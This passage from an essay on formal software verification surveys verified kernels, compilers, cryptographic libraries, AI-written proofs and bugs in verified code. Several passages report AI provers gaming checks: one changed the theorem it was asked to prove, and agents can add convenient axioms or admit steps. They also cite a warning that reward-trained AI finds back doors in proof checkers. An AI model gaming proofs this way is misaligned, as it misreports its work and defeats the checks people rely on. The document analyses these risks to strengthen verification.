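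The last row shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. To let programs answer requests faster, the team had the kernel create a single-use capability (a token that gives its holder access to some object) when a request arrived and delete it after the reply. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under careful constraints, and many invariants relied on that. The change made it do both on the fly, in many more places. Some conditions that the proof needed there turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

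Changes to code also caused problems for more automatic methods. According to a 2026 talk by the developers of Lean, the automatic solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but minor edits to the code broke proofs of whole programs.

Klein and colleagues report that maintainers of the verified kernel no longer had to make one common type of change, fixing implementation bugs in the verified code.

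### Where the specification is short

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into a processor's instructions. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, wrote it and proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The code and proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. The code CompCert produces runs about 12 percent slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at a common optimization setting.

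The computer scientist John Regehr and colleagues tested CompCert with a tool that generates random C programs. They found 325 bugs in various compilers, and the few in CompCert lay outside what Leroy had proved. They spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert's verified part produce wrong code, and failed.

CompCert took much less work than seL4 mainly because it needed less proof. The seL4 team wrote about 165,000 lines of kernel-specific proof in 11 person-years, or 15,000 lines per person-year. Leroy's project produced 14,000 lines per person-year, counting the code. Fisher and colleagues give two reasons why CompCert needed a shorter proof. A compiler works in more than ten passes, so the proof could cover them one at a time. Its specification is also short, since it requires only that the output do nothing the source program doesn't allow. A kernel's behavior can't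 be specified so briefly, and seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code.

A short specification also makes the result easier to trust, because a person still has to read it. If it is nearly as long as the program, reading it takes almost as much work as reading the program itself.

Cryptography is especially well suited to proof. Its algorithms have published standards that experts have already examined, but the code that implements them is long and intricate because it has to be fast. A mistake in that code can undermine everything that relies on it. Firefox and Chrome already include verified cryptographic routines, and the makers of two major operating systems have published proofs for theirs.

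In May 2026, Apple released its proofs covering ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that should withstand quantum computers. Apple's cryptographic library runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices. In one of Apple's examples, a C routine adds two polynomials by looping through the coefficients one by one, while the shorter specification just adds the two lists.

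Apple's engineers rewrote the C code as a model in Cryptol, a language from Galois, and used another Galois tool to check that the model matches the code. They translated the model into Isabelle automatically and the official standard by hand, then proved the two equivalent in more than 50,000 steps. They also proved that each of the fastest routines, which are in hand-written assembly, does the same as the C routine it replaces.

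The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have corrupted results without any test detecting it. Apple still assumes its compiler is correct, and it relies on conventional testing for some message sizes and on testing to find leaks of secret information.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes new Rust code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and the Azure cloud. In C, two pointers may lead to the same memory, so at every write a proof has to account for anything else that might have changed. Rust's rules on which references may change a piece of data remove most of that work. A tool called Aeneas can therefore turn a Rust function that alters a list in place into a mathematical function that takes one list and returns another. Microsoft's engineers then prove in Lean that this function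 gives the result the cryptographic standard requires.

Microsoft's Lean specification follows the text of the official standard almost line by line, so a cryptographer can compare the two. Engineers can also run it on the official test cases. The first release includes complete proofs for the code for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 that preview versions of Windows now use. The proofs assume that specially reviewed models of some processor instructions are correct.

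Microsoft expects the code to keep changing, so its tools regenerate the mathematical model and recheck the proofs after an edit. If a proof fails, either it needs repair or the edit introduced a mistake. AI agents now do much of the writing and repairing, while people review the specifications.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a verified component called SampCert to protect privacy in its Clean Rooms service. The service can add random noise to statistics so that the results reveal very little about any one person, a technique called differential privacy. The noise has to follow a precise distribution, and in real systems, rounding errors and faulty random number generators have let private information leak. SampCert draws the noise using methods that its developers proved correct in Lean. The requirement is easy to state, but the proof takes more than 12,000 lines and uses Fourier analysis.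 According to Lean's developers, SampCert is also more than twice as fast as a widely known unverified library at drawing one common type of noise.

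## Experiments in which AI writes the proofs

The software consultancy Tweag (2026) observes that, until recently, most software projects decided that formal methods would not earn back their cost. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 illustrate that cost. Buterin's second claim is that AI removes this obstacle.

In autumn 2026, two experiments had AI write proofs about software that people already use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Less than three weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Each project took only weeks.

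### How an agent and a proof checker work together

Somebody first chooses the statement to prove. An AI agent writes a few steps of a proof, and the proof assistant either accepts them or returns an error and the goal, meaning what remains to be proved. The agent reads the goal, changes its approach and tries again, as often as its budget allows. Kleppmann thinks few tasks suit language models better, because the proof assistant rejects any nonsense they make up.

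In the earlier example of the 64-byte buffer, the faulty program copies a message one byte at a time, writing byte i to position i, counting from 0. To show that every write stays inside the buffer, the agent has to prove that i < 64. The loop only guarantees that i < len, where len is the length of the message, so the agent must also prove that len ≤ 64. Nothing in the program implies this, so no agent could finish the proof, however capable it was.

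An agent can get stuck at the same goal in the patched program, which rejects long messages before the loop starts. There, the agent has failed to establish that len ≤ 64 still holds inside the loop. Adding an invariant that len is at most 64 on every pass completes the proof. A stuck proof may therefore mean a missing idea or a real bug, and the checker's output looks the same either way. The agent can tell which by searching for an input that makes the goal false. A 65-byte message does this for the faulty program, but no such message exists for the patched one.

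A badly behaved agent can also change the statement it was asked to prove, as Leanstral once did to Buterin. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's chief architect, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, is very good at finding back doors in proof assistants. De Moura's defense is Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof and has several independent versions. The kernel can reject an invalid proof, but it can't detect that the theorem has been changed.

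Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* is more reassuring about the AI's behaviour. The company had Claude Opus verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL and never caught it taking a shortcut. Where human mistakes in the trusted definitions had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version that the paper claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier and the checker would have accepted either. But this was one project with one model, and Succinct's engineers found most of the problems only after building their own tool to audit the result.

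### What AI provers could do at the start of 2026

When Anthropic's coding agent was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could finish many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". The Ethereum Foundation's project to verify zero-knowledge virtual machines gives a more detailed picture of how people and AI divide the work. These machines run programs and issue STARK certificates, Buterin's best example of a target for proof.

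In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated eight pieces of such code from Rust into Lean with Aeneas, the tool Microsoft uses, and a similar one called Hax. They wrote the specifications for simple targets by hand and took the rest from ArkLib, a Lean library that defines the cryptographic protocols behind these certificates. They then proved that the translated code matches the specifications, partly by hand and partly with two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

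One of the functions decides how much of the remaining work a protocol called FRI should do in its next round. In its simplest case, it returns the smaller of the distance left to go and a fixed maximum. The team wanted to prove two theorems, that the result never exceeds the maximum and that it never exceeds the distance. In the Lean files, both proofs were still "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof.

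Aleph supplied both proofs in February 2026. The function computes the distance by subtraction and fails if the answer would be negative, so Aleph first proved that if the whole calculation succeeds, each step in it succeeded. It then proved that the smaller of two numbers a and b is at most b. The first theorem follows from these two facts. Aleph also found that this theorem does not need the assumption that the current height exceeds the final one, which the second theorem needs because it concerns the subtraction itself.

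This is tidy work, but any programmer could see at a glance that the smaller of two numbers exceeds neither. The harder obligations went differently. Each round of FRI "folds" a polynomial to half its size. To fold f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³ with the number β = 10, split the coefficients into those of the even powers (3 and 2) and those of the odd powers (5 and 4), then add β times the odd ones to the even ones:

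- 3 + 10 × 5 = 53
- 2 + 10 × 4 = 42

A mistake in the folding step would silently invalidate every certificate the machine issues. The team proved that the Rust code for this step gives the same result as ArkLib's definition of the fold. No existing lemma in Lean's mathematical library was enough, and the AI provers could not finish without a person to direct them. People also had to find the loop invariants and choose what to assume about outside components.

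Klaus and colleagues concluded that AI multiplied the productivity of proof engineers without changing the nature of the work. They acknowledged that their data set was tiny, consisting of two theorems and some informal trials. They expected the division of labor to shift, and it did within months.

ArkLib was still growing in May 2026. It covered FRI and several other protocols at an abstract level, and the team contributed improvements to it as they worked. Its theorems apply only to the protocols' design until someone connects the abstract protocols to all of the code that runs.

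### Turning a test into a theorem

People still have to write the specification, which Tolmach and Klaus regard as the new bottleneck. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of that work by using fuzz tests that developers of popular libraries had already written, which are close to specifications.

A fuzz test is a short program that takes whatever bytes the fuzzer generates, passes them to the library and crashes if something goes wrong. Suppose a library compresses data by replacing each run of a repeated byte with a count and the byte, so that "aaaa" becomes "4a". A natural test compresses the input, decompresses the result and halts with an error unless it gets the original back. Running the test checks one input at a time. The corresponding theorem covers them all:

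- For every input x shorter than 64 MB, the test program run on x exits normally.

Now suppose the library stores the count in a single byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. A run of 256 identical bytes makes the count wrap around to 0, and decompression returns nothing. A fuzzer finds this bug only if it happens to generate such a run.

An agent that tries to prove the theorem runs into the problem immediately, because proving that decompression restores a run requires showing that the count fits in a byte. The remaining goal, "the length of the run is at most 255", is false for a run of 256. Once a developer changes the code to split longer runs, the agent can prove the theorem by working through the input run by run.

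Without a size limit, a theorem would often be false for uninteresting reasons, because a program has a fixed amount of memory and its counters may overflow on enormous inputs. The 64 MB limit is far larger than most messages an attacker could send to a parser, but a service that accepts large file uploads would need to check their size separately.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem took their tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. The libraries tested have already been fuzzed heavily, so they are a fair test of what proof adds. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test entry points exit without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks.

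The theorems are about programs compiled to machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, so Claude did not have to assume that the compiler works, and the developers did not have to rewrite anything in a language made for verification. The drawback is that the proofs are long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

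Keles, a researcher who writes on software testing, puts the total at a billion lines in the post *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). It hardly matters which figure is right, since nobody is going to read the proofs. Rocq's kernel checks them, and people only need to examine the theorems, the model of the processor and the few other parts that the kernel does not check.

OpenNET reports that during these attempts Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. They included logical errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Across the 123 libraries, that averages more than one bug each. In the breach model's terms, the fuzzers' d was well short of 1. The proofs then removed every remaining crash of the kind they cover.

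However, a proof covers only the code its test reaches, and the 123 libraries have 239 entry points, an average of about two each. If a test exercises a parser but never calls the function that writes files, the theorem doesn't cover that function. Most of the theorems also concern crashes and failed assertions, so a library could satisfy them and still leak a password or accept a forged signature, unless its test checks for those problems.

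The model of the machine treats each program as running alone in a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs therefore do not cover errors that arise when threads interfere with one another, when a program loads libraries as it starts, or when the hardware malfunctions. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load a different version of the standard C library.

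The 239 entry points are only the successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. That is good practice, because anyone can now try the failed targets with another model. The failures also mean that the result does not show Claude can produce a proof for any library it is given.

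Two further experiments in the study covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used a verification tool called Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description's accuracy, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases and differed on around 850 programs, all of which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

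### Signal's code as it runs on a phone

Anthropic could produce its theorems in bulk because a crash is the same thing in every program. Google DeepMind tried to prove properties specific to the protocol used by Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The protocol's reference implementation is libsignal. The two parts of the protocol that matter most here are PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH is a handshake by which two people agree on a secret key, with protection against future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they talk.

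Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the code provides four things:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that the two people agree on.
- Authentication: a message really comes from the person it appears to come from.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation recovers, so that later messages are secret again.

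An AI agent wrote the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approved it. A team of other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, which prevents an agent from succeeding by changing the theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement, gives only "over three million".) The proofs rest on about 26,000 unproved lines that people have to trust. These lines contain the specification and a description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design. There are about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, so people have far less to read. But 26,000 lines is still more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, and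 reviewing them at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours. The description of the processor has to be checked only once, since other projects can reuse it.

The proofs are either symbolic or computational. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key, and shows that an attacker who intercepts and recombines messages never learns the secret. A computational proof is more realistic. It treats an attacker as a program with limited computing power and shows that the attacker has only a tiny chance of success if the underlying ciphers are as strong as cryptographers believe.

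EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains how the team did the verification. The computational proofs cover attackers without quantum computers. The guarantee against a future quantum attacker is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake. The evidence is therefore weakest for quantum attacks, the threat that led Signal's designers to add the newest parts of the protocol.

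According to the article, the agents verified a small command-line program that contains code from libsignal, sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs do not cover group chats, the rest of libsignal or the app. They also exclude key generation, which is a serious omission because an attacker who could predict the keys would not need to attack anything else.

To test whether the theorems would catch real bugs, DeepMind put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each one violates a symbolic security theorem. The specification therefore excludes at least these two mistakes, but the sample is small and the team knew about both bugs beforehand.

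The project took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review. Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the code.

### Proofs about a copy in Lean

According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, the Beneficial AI Foundation funds Signal Shot, a separate program to produce a machine-checked proof of Signal's messaging software in Lean. Under the plan de Moura presented on 1 April 2026, the program would take a different route, translating Signal's Rust code into Lean with Aeneas and having AI prove the translated code correct. Runtime Verification plans to take part.

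Signal Shot is still useful after DeepMind's result because a theorem about machine code covers only one compiled program, and developers compile a new one for every release. A proof about the Rust source is easier for Signal's programmers to follow and repair, and it applies to every processor, but anyone relying on it has to trust the translator and the compiler.

De Moura's main evidence that the plan was feasible came from zlib. An AI with no special training in proof converted the C library to Lean, and the converted version passed zlib's test suite. The AI then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, at every compression level, for data under 1 GB. De Moura concludes that the barrier is now the platform's readiness rather than AI's ability. He leads the platform's development, so he has an interest in people investing in it, but he would gain little by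 admitting that it was holding back progress.

The zlib theorem is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a compressor that left its input unchanged would also satisfy it, as long as the decompressor did the same. The test suite rules out such a compressor, and Claude's later proof about the Linux kernel's zlib rules it out by theorem, because the RFC fixes the data format. Second, the theorem is about the Lean version, so people who keep running the C library don't benefit from it directly. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a language model's translation is only its interpretation of the original. They suggest running the copy and the original on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some mistakes with little effort but can't prove that no others remain.

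In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI to write proofs on a large scale. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof. A function counted only after an agent that had not written the copy had reviewed it. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16 percent of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas in 613,318 lines of Lean.

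Python has no precise written definition, so these theorems cannot show that CPython is correct. Writing them does force somebody to state what each function does in every odd case, such as when an object changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. This produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. At this stage the bug reports are more useful than the theorems, because fixing those bugs helps everyone who installs the update, and proofs about a copy of a sixth of the interpreter don't protect anyone.

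### Ordinary PCs and servers

Anthropic's choice of RISC-V made its work somewhat less relevant, since most PCs and servers use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 to verify x86 binaries, and shows how much harder x86 is to work with than RISC-V.

C programs on Linux normally use glibc, a version of the standard C library tuned for speed. Before a program's own code begins, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct start-up instructions as musl, the simpler library Anthropic used, runs on RISC-V. Part of the start-up compares two pieces of text. In musl this takes 14 instructions, four of them jumps. On the processor Zellic used, glibc selects a version with 316 instructions, 45 jumps and 12 places where the routine can end. An agent has to reason about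 all of them before it reaches the first line of the program it is verifying.

Zellic and V12 began work in mid-September 2026, using frontier models guided by human experts. By 30 October they had a Lean model of how a single-threaded program runs on x86 under Linux, and a proof about a small program's run from loading to exit. Leip believes that nobody had published such a proof before.

The theorem has many conditions. It guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends as specified, but it allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up. The proof assumes that the program runs on one particular processor, that the system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Within six weeks, the team had a framework and one convincing demonstration of it. Zellic sells security audits, so it has an incentive to present this work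 favorably, but it has released the model and the proofs, and anyone with Lean can check them.

### What people still supply, and what it costs

| Study | Code the proof is about | What the proof guarantees | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 239 test entry points, compiled for RISC-V | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Fuzz tests, written earlier for other reasons |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | One Arm program built with libsignal | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one chats | Guidance and approval of the specification |
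| Leip | A small x86 program with glibc | The program ends as specified if its main function starts | Expert guidance throughout |
| Klaus and colleagues | Lean translations of eight Rust targets | The code matches its mathematical definition | Specifications, invariants and the harder proofs |
| de Moura | zlib, rewritten in Lean | Decompression restores data under 1 GB | The original library and its tests |
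| Andrews and Zhang | Lean copies of 4,071 CPython functions | Stated properties of each function | CPython itself, as the standard to copy |

The share of the work done by people fell quickly. In the spring, Klaus and colleagues still found every loop invariant by hand. By October Claude must have been finding its own, because a parser that handles 64 MB of input is full of loops and no team could have written invariants for 123 libraries in a few weeks. People still decide what to prove, and the studies differ mostly in how they reduced that work. Anthropic reused tests, while DeepMind had an agent draft the specification for people to correct.

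At the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, DeepMind's 6.5 million lines would have taken about 430 person-years, and Anthropic's 180 million about 12,000. Those figures overstate the achievement, because proofs about machine code need many more steps than proofs about C, and an agent does not need to keep its proofs short. Anthropic's theorems are also much weaker than seL4's, since a program that never crashes may still do the wrong thing. But even if the agents' proofs were 20 times longer than necessary, DeepMind's would represent more than 20 person-years of expert work, done in four weeks.

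Smaller projects have had similar results. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that it took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less effective, to prove that under one blockchain design, any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees. Succinct found that verifying VEIL took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, and the work exposed a bug. Lean's developers quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

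These figures all measure time, but a project's cost depends just as much on how many agents ran in parallel and how much computing they used. Anthropic and Google used models they build themselves, and both had verification specialists. A volunteer who maintains an XML library has neither, which matters because defensive accelerationism aims to make protection widely available. For now, the volunteer's cheapest way to get a proof is for a large company to decide that the library is important enough to verify.

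Maintaining the proofs will add to the cost. Microsoft's proofs adapt when its engineers rewrite cryptographic code, but the theorem stays the same because a published standard fixes it. An ordinary application's behavior changes from one release to the next, so somebody has to revise the specification before any agent can start on the proof.

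## Bugs in verified software and the assumptions under a proof

A proof leaves its specification and its trusted computing base unchecked. Researchers have found many bugs in verified software, most of them in places the proofs did not cover.

### Code that nobody proved

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues published the tests that found CompCert's few errors. They generated random C programs that each had only one correct output, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from all the others, that compiler is probably wrong. Nobody has to predict what might go wrong, so the method also tests parts of a compiler that its developers never specified.

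Random programs also exposed a later bug in CompCert-KVX, a version of the compiler for another family of processors. Buterin quotes the bug report. The compiler's last stage, which prints the chosen instructions as text, printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. CompCert-KVX used the instruction only for one rare pattern, and the proof did not cover the printing stage.

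In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same weakness in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that have to keep shared data consistent. The researchers read the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, such as those about what happens when a disk or network operation fails, and mostly arose where verified code met unverified code. The researchers then built a tool to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

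*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives the best long record of bugs in verified software. Bhargavan helped build HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. The library has 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified "stubs" that connect the code to each type of machine. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the library's specifications. Users found bugs in the stubs more often, although the stubs add only about 1.3 percent to the code.

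Proof leaves most of the remaining flaws in a small area, so developers know where to search, but so do attackers.

### A wrong model of the processor

Yang and colleagues also found a CompCert bug that came from the description of the hardware. A PowerPC program reserves memory with an instruction that moves a pointer by a given number of bytes. The instruction has 16 bits for that number, so it must be between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432.

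CompCert's model of the PowerPC set no limit on the number, because its developers relied on the assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, to reject out-of-range values. The instruction worked in the model, so the proof succeeded. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into 21,104 and moved the pointer in the wrong direction.

A wrong model can do more damage when developers write it as axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so a single false axiom undermines every proof that uses it. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found such a case in libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library. A wrong specification of multiplication made its proofs about Intel's AVX2 instructions unsound.

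### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen maintains the library libcrux and uses Hax to translate its Rust code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code gave different keys and signatures on different machines for the same input. Kobeissi, whom Buterin quotes, explains that on Arm processors without special instructions for the hash function SHA-3, the library used substitute code that passed the wrong numbers to a shift operation and corrupted the hash. Nobody had finished proving that code correct. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, says he introduced the bug, in code that his newer Arm machines never ran.

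Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries on 5 February 2026. One was in hpke-rs, a library that Signal's code depends on. The library numbers messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption then reuses a value that must never repeat under the same key, which lets an attacker recover or forge messages.

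Bhargavan replied a week later that libcrux is a young library with both verified and unverified parts, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He invited people to look for one.

In Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen), the company answered with three. The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens them to d bits before sending them. To restore a number from its short form y, the receiver multiplies y by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

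restored value = (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

The specification added 1,664 where it should have added 2^(d−1). The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shortening a number, which divides by 3,329. Somebody had apparently copied it from that formula.

| Bits kept (d) | Short form (y) | Result under the specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
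| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Symbolic Software says the two formulas disagree on every input at each size ML-KEM uses. That is true for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, but at 11 bits they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The second fault was a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

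In all three cases the running code was correct, so these faults gave no user a wrong result. They show that nobody had run the proofs. Correct code can't match a wrong formula, so checking the proof of the rounding code would have exposed the bad constant. But the build system "admitted" that proof, meaning it accepted it without checking, and the bad constant lasted 18 months. The build system also skipped the slowest modules by default, including the one with the false lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated script that switched those checks on. Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

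Bhargavan had written that any change to the repository must pass re-verification before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software has the better evidence on this point, since anyone can read the build files it cites. Bhargavan's narrower claim is better supported, because none of the three faults is a bug in code whose proof somebody had completed and run.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes on the grounds that they were not made in good faith, and four days later merged the same fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. It also complains that Bhargavan's reply left out four of the six known vulnerabilities, including the repeating counter. Symbolic Software (2026) had earlier criticized Cryspen for announcing Valsorda's bug only through an advisory database that most developers never check. Bhargavan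 asks reviewers to work constructively with a small team and be patient while it investigates. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and Cryspen's reputation depends on its verified code.

Kobeissi's paper now lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, made messages fail to decrypt in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in whether developers documented the limits of the proofs, ran the proofs automatically and told users plainly what was covered.

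### A proof with a property missing

A specification can also be correct in every line but leave out the attack that matters. Buterin takes an early example from the cryptographers Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption method with a proof of security. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from their encrypted forms can also find the two primes, which cryptographers believe is very hard for large n.

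Ronald Rivest pointed out that the same proof describes an attack. Suppose n is 77 and the attacker picks the number 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The attacker persuades the key's owner to decrypt 23. But 23 has four square roots here (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the owner can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If the owner answers 32, the attacker finds the other prime, 11, in the same way. The attacker learns nothing from 10 or 67, so each attempt works half the time.

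Rabin's theorem was true, but it covered only attackers who cannot get anything decrypted. Menezes and Koblitz collected several such cases and argued that designing a system to be provable can make it fail in ways its designers never considered.

### Hardware that leaks

Even a complete proof about a program's behavior usually doesn't cover how long the program takes or how much power it uses. An attacker who measures these side effects is using a side channel.

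Suppose a program reads byte i of a 64-byte buffer only after checking that i is less than 64. The check makes it easy to prove that the program never uses a byte from outside the buffer. But a fast processor guesses the outcome of the check and starts on the next instructions before the check finishes. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but by then it may have read a secret byte beyond the buffer and used it to choose which piece of memory to load into the cache, a small, fast store. An attacker can learn the byte by timing later reads to find out which piece is in the cache. Researchers disclosed this attack, called Spectre, in January 2018. The proof is still valid for a model of the processor that has no guessing, cache or clock.

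Compilers can open side channels too. Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, and an optimizing compiler may turn it into code that branches on the key. Bhargavan says libcrux has this problem, as do other high-level cryptographic libraries. He says Cryspen tries to limit it through careful coding but has no proof about the compiled program. He hopes to add one with tools that analyze binaries.

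### Flaws in the checker

In 2015 Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found a way to prove a false statement in Coq (now Rocq). The bug was in an evaluator that Coq uses to speed up calculations inside proofs. If a type had more than 256 cases, the case number no longer fitted in one byte, and the evaluator confused some cases with others. Coq would then accept a proof that two different cases were equal, which can be used to prove anything. Coq's separate checking program did not use the evaluator, so it did not have the bug.

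People are unlikely to rely on a bug like this by accident, because an honest proof would have to happen to include exactly the calculation that triggers it. Such flaws were therefore a minor worry while people wrote the proofs, but Terence Tao warned that AI trained by reward is very good at finding back doors like these.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

An agent that can't finish a proof can weaken the theorem (as Leanstral did when Buterin used it), add a convenient axiom, or mark a step as admitted. Automated checks catch all three if somebody runs them. DeepMind's system already checked its proofs against the approved specification, and Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, including the one that marks missing proofs. In libcrux, people wrongly added axioms and admitted steps without AI.

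Unread specifications are a harder problem. A wrong constant remained for 18 months in a file that experts wrote and anyone could inspect, and agents can now produce specifications far faster than people can read them. People already had to trust about 26,000 lines in Google DeepMind's Signal proof. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it published four papers on cryptography along with proofs in Lean. Lean's kernel checks that the proofs establish the formal statements, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. If the model that wrote a statement and the model that reviewed it misread the mathematics in the same way, the kernel would not detect the error.

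One of the three remedies in use is to check each proof with several independent checkers, which Lean already has. This protects against a bug in any one checker, like those found in Coq's, but not against a theorem that states the wrong property.

Readable specifications help with that. Bhargavan's team is trying out specifications written in Rust instead of F*, so that the programmers who know the code can review them, much as cryptographers can review Microsoft's specifications.

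Redundancy, which Buterin favors, would have caught the wrong libcrux constant with almost no effort. Restoring zero should always give zero, and one run of the specification on that input returns 832. But redundancy catches slips rather than problems like Rabin's, which came from an attacker he had not considered.

AI can also do much of the checking. An agent told to finish the admitted rounding proof would soon get stuck on a plainly false equation such as 832 = 0. People would still have to check that it reported the problem instead of editing the equation.

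### Problems that have to stay hard

Every theorem about encryption also rests on mathematics that nobody has proved. Buterin's essay reproduces a Lean theorem about X3DH, Signal's older method for agreeing on a key. In words, it is:

eavesdropper's advantage ≤ advantage of a related program at the DDH problem

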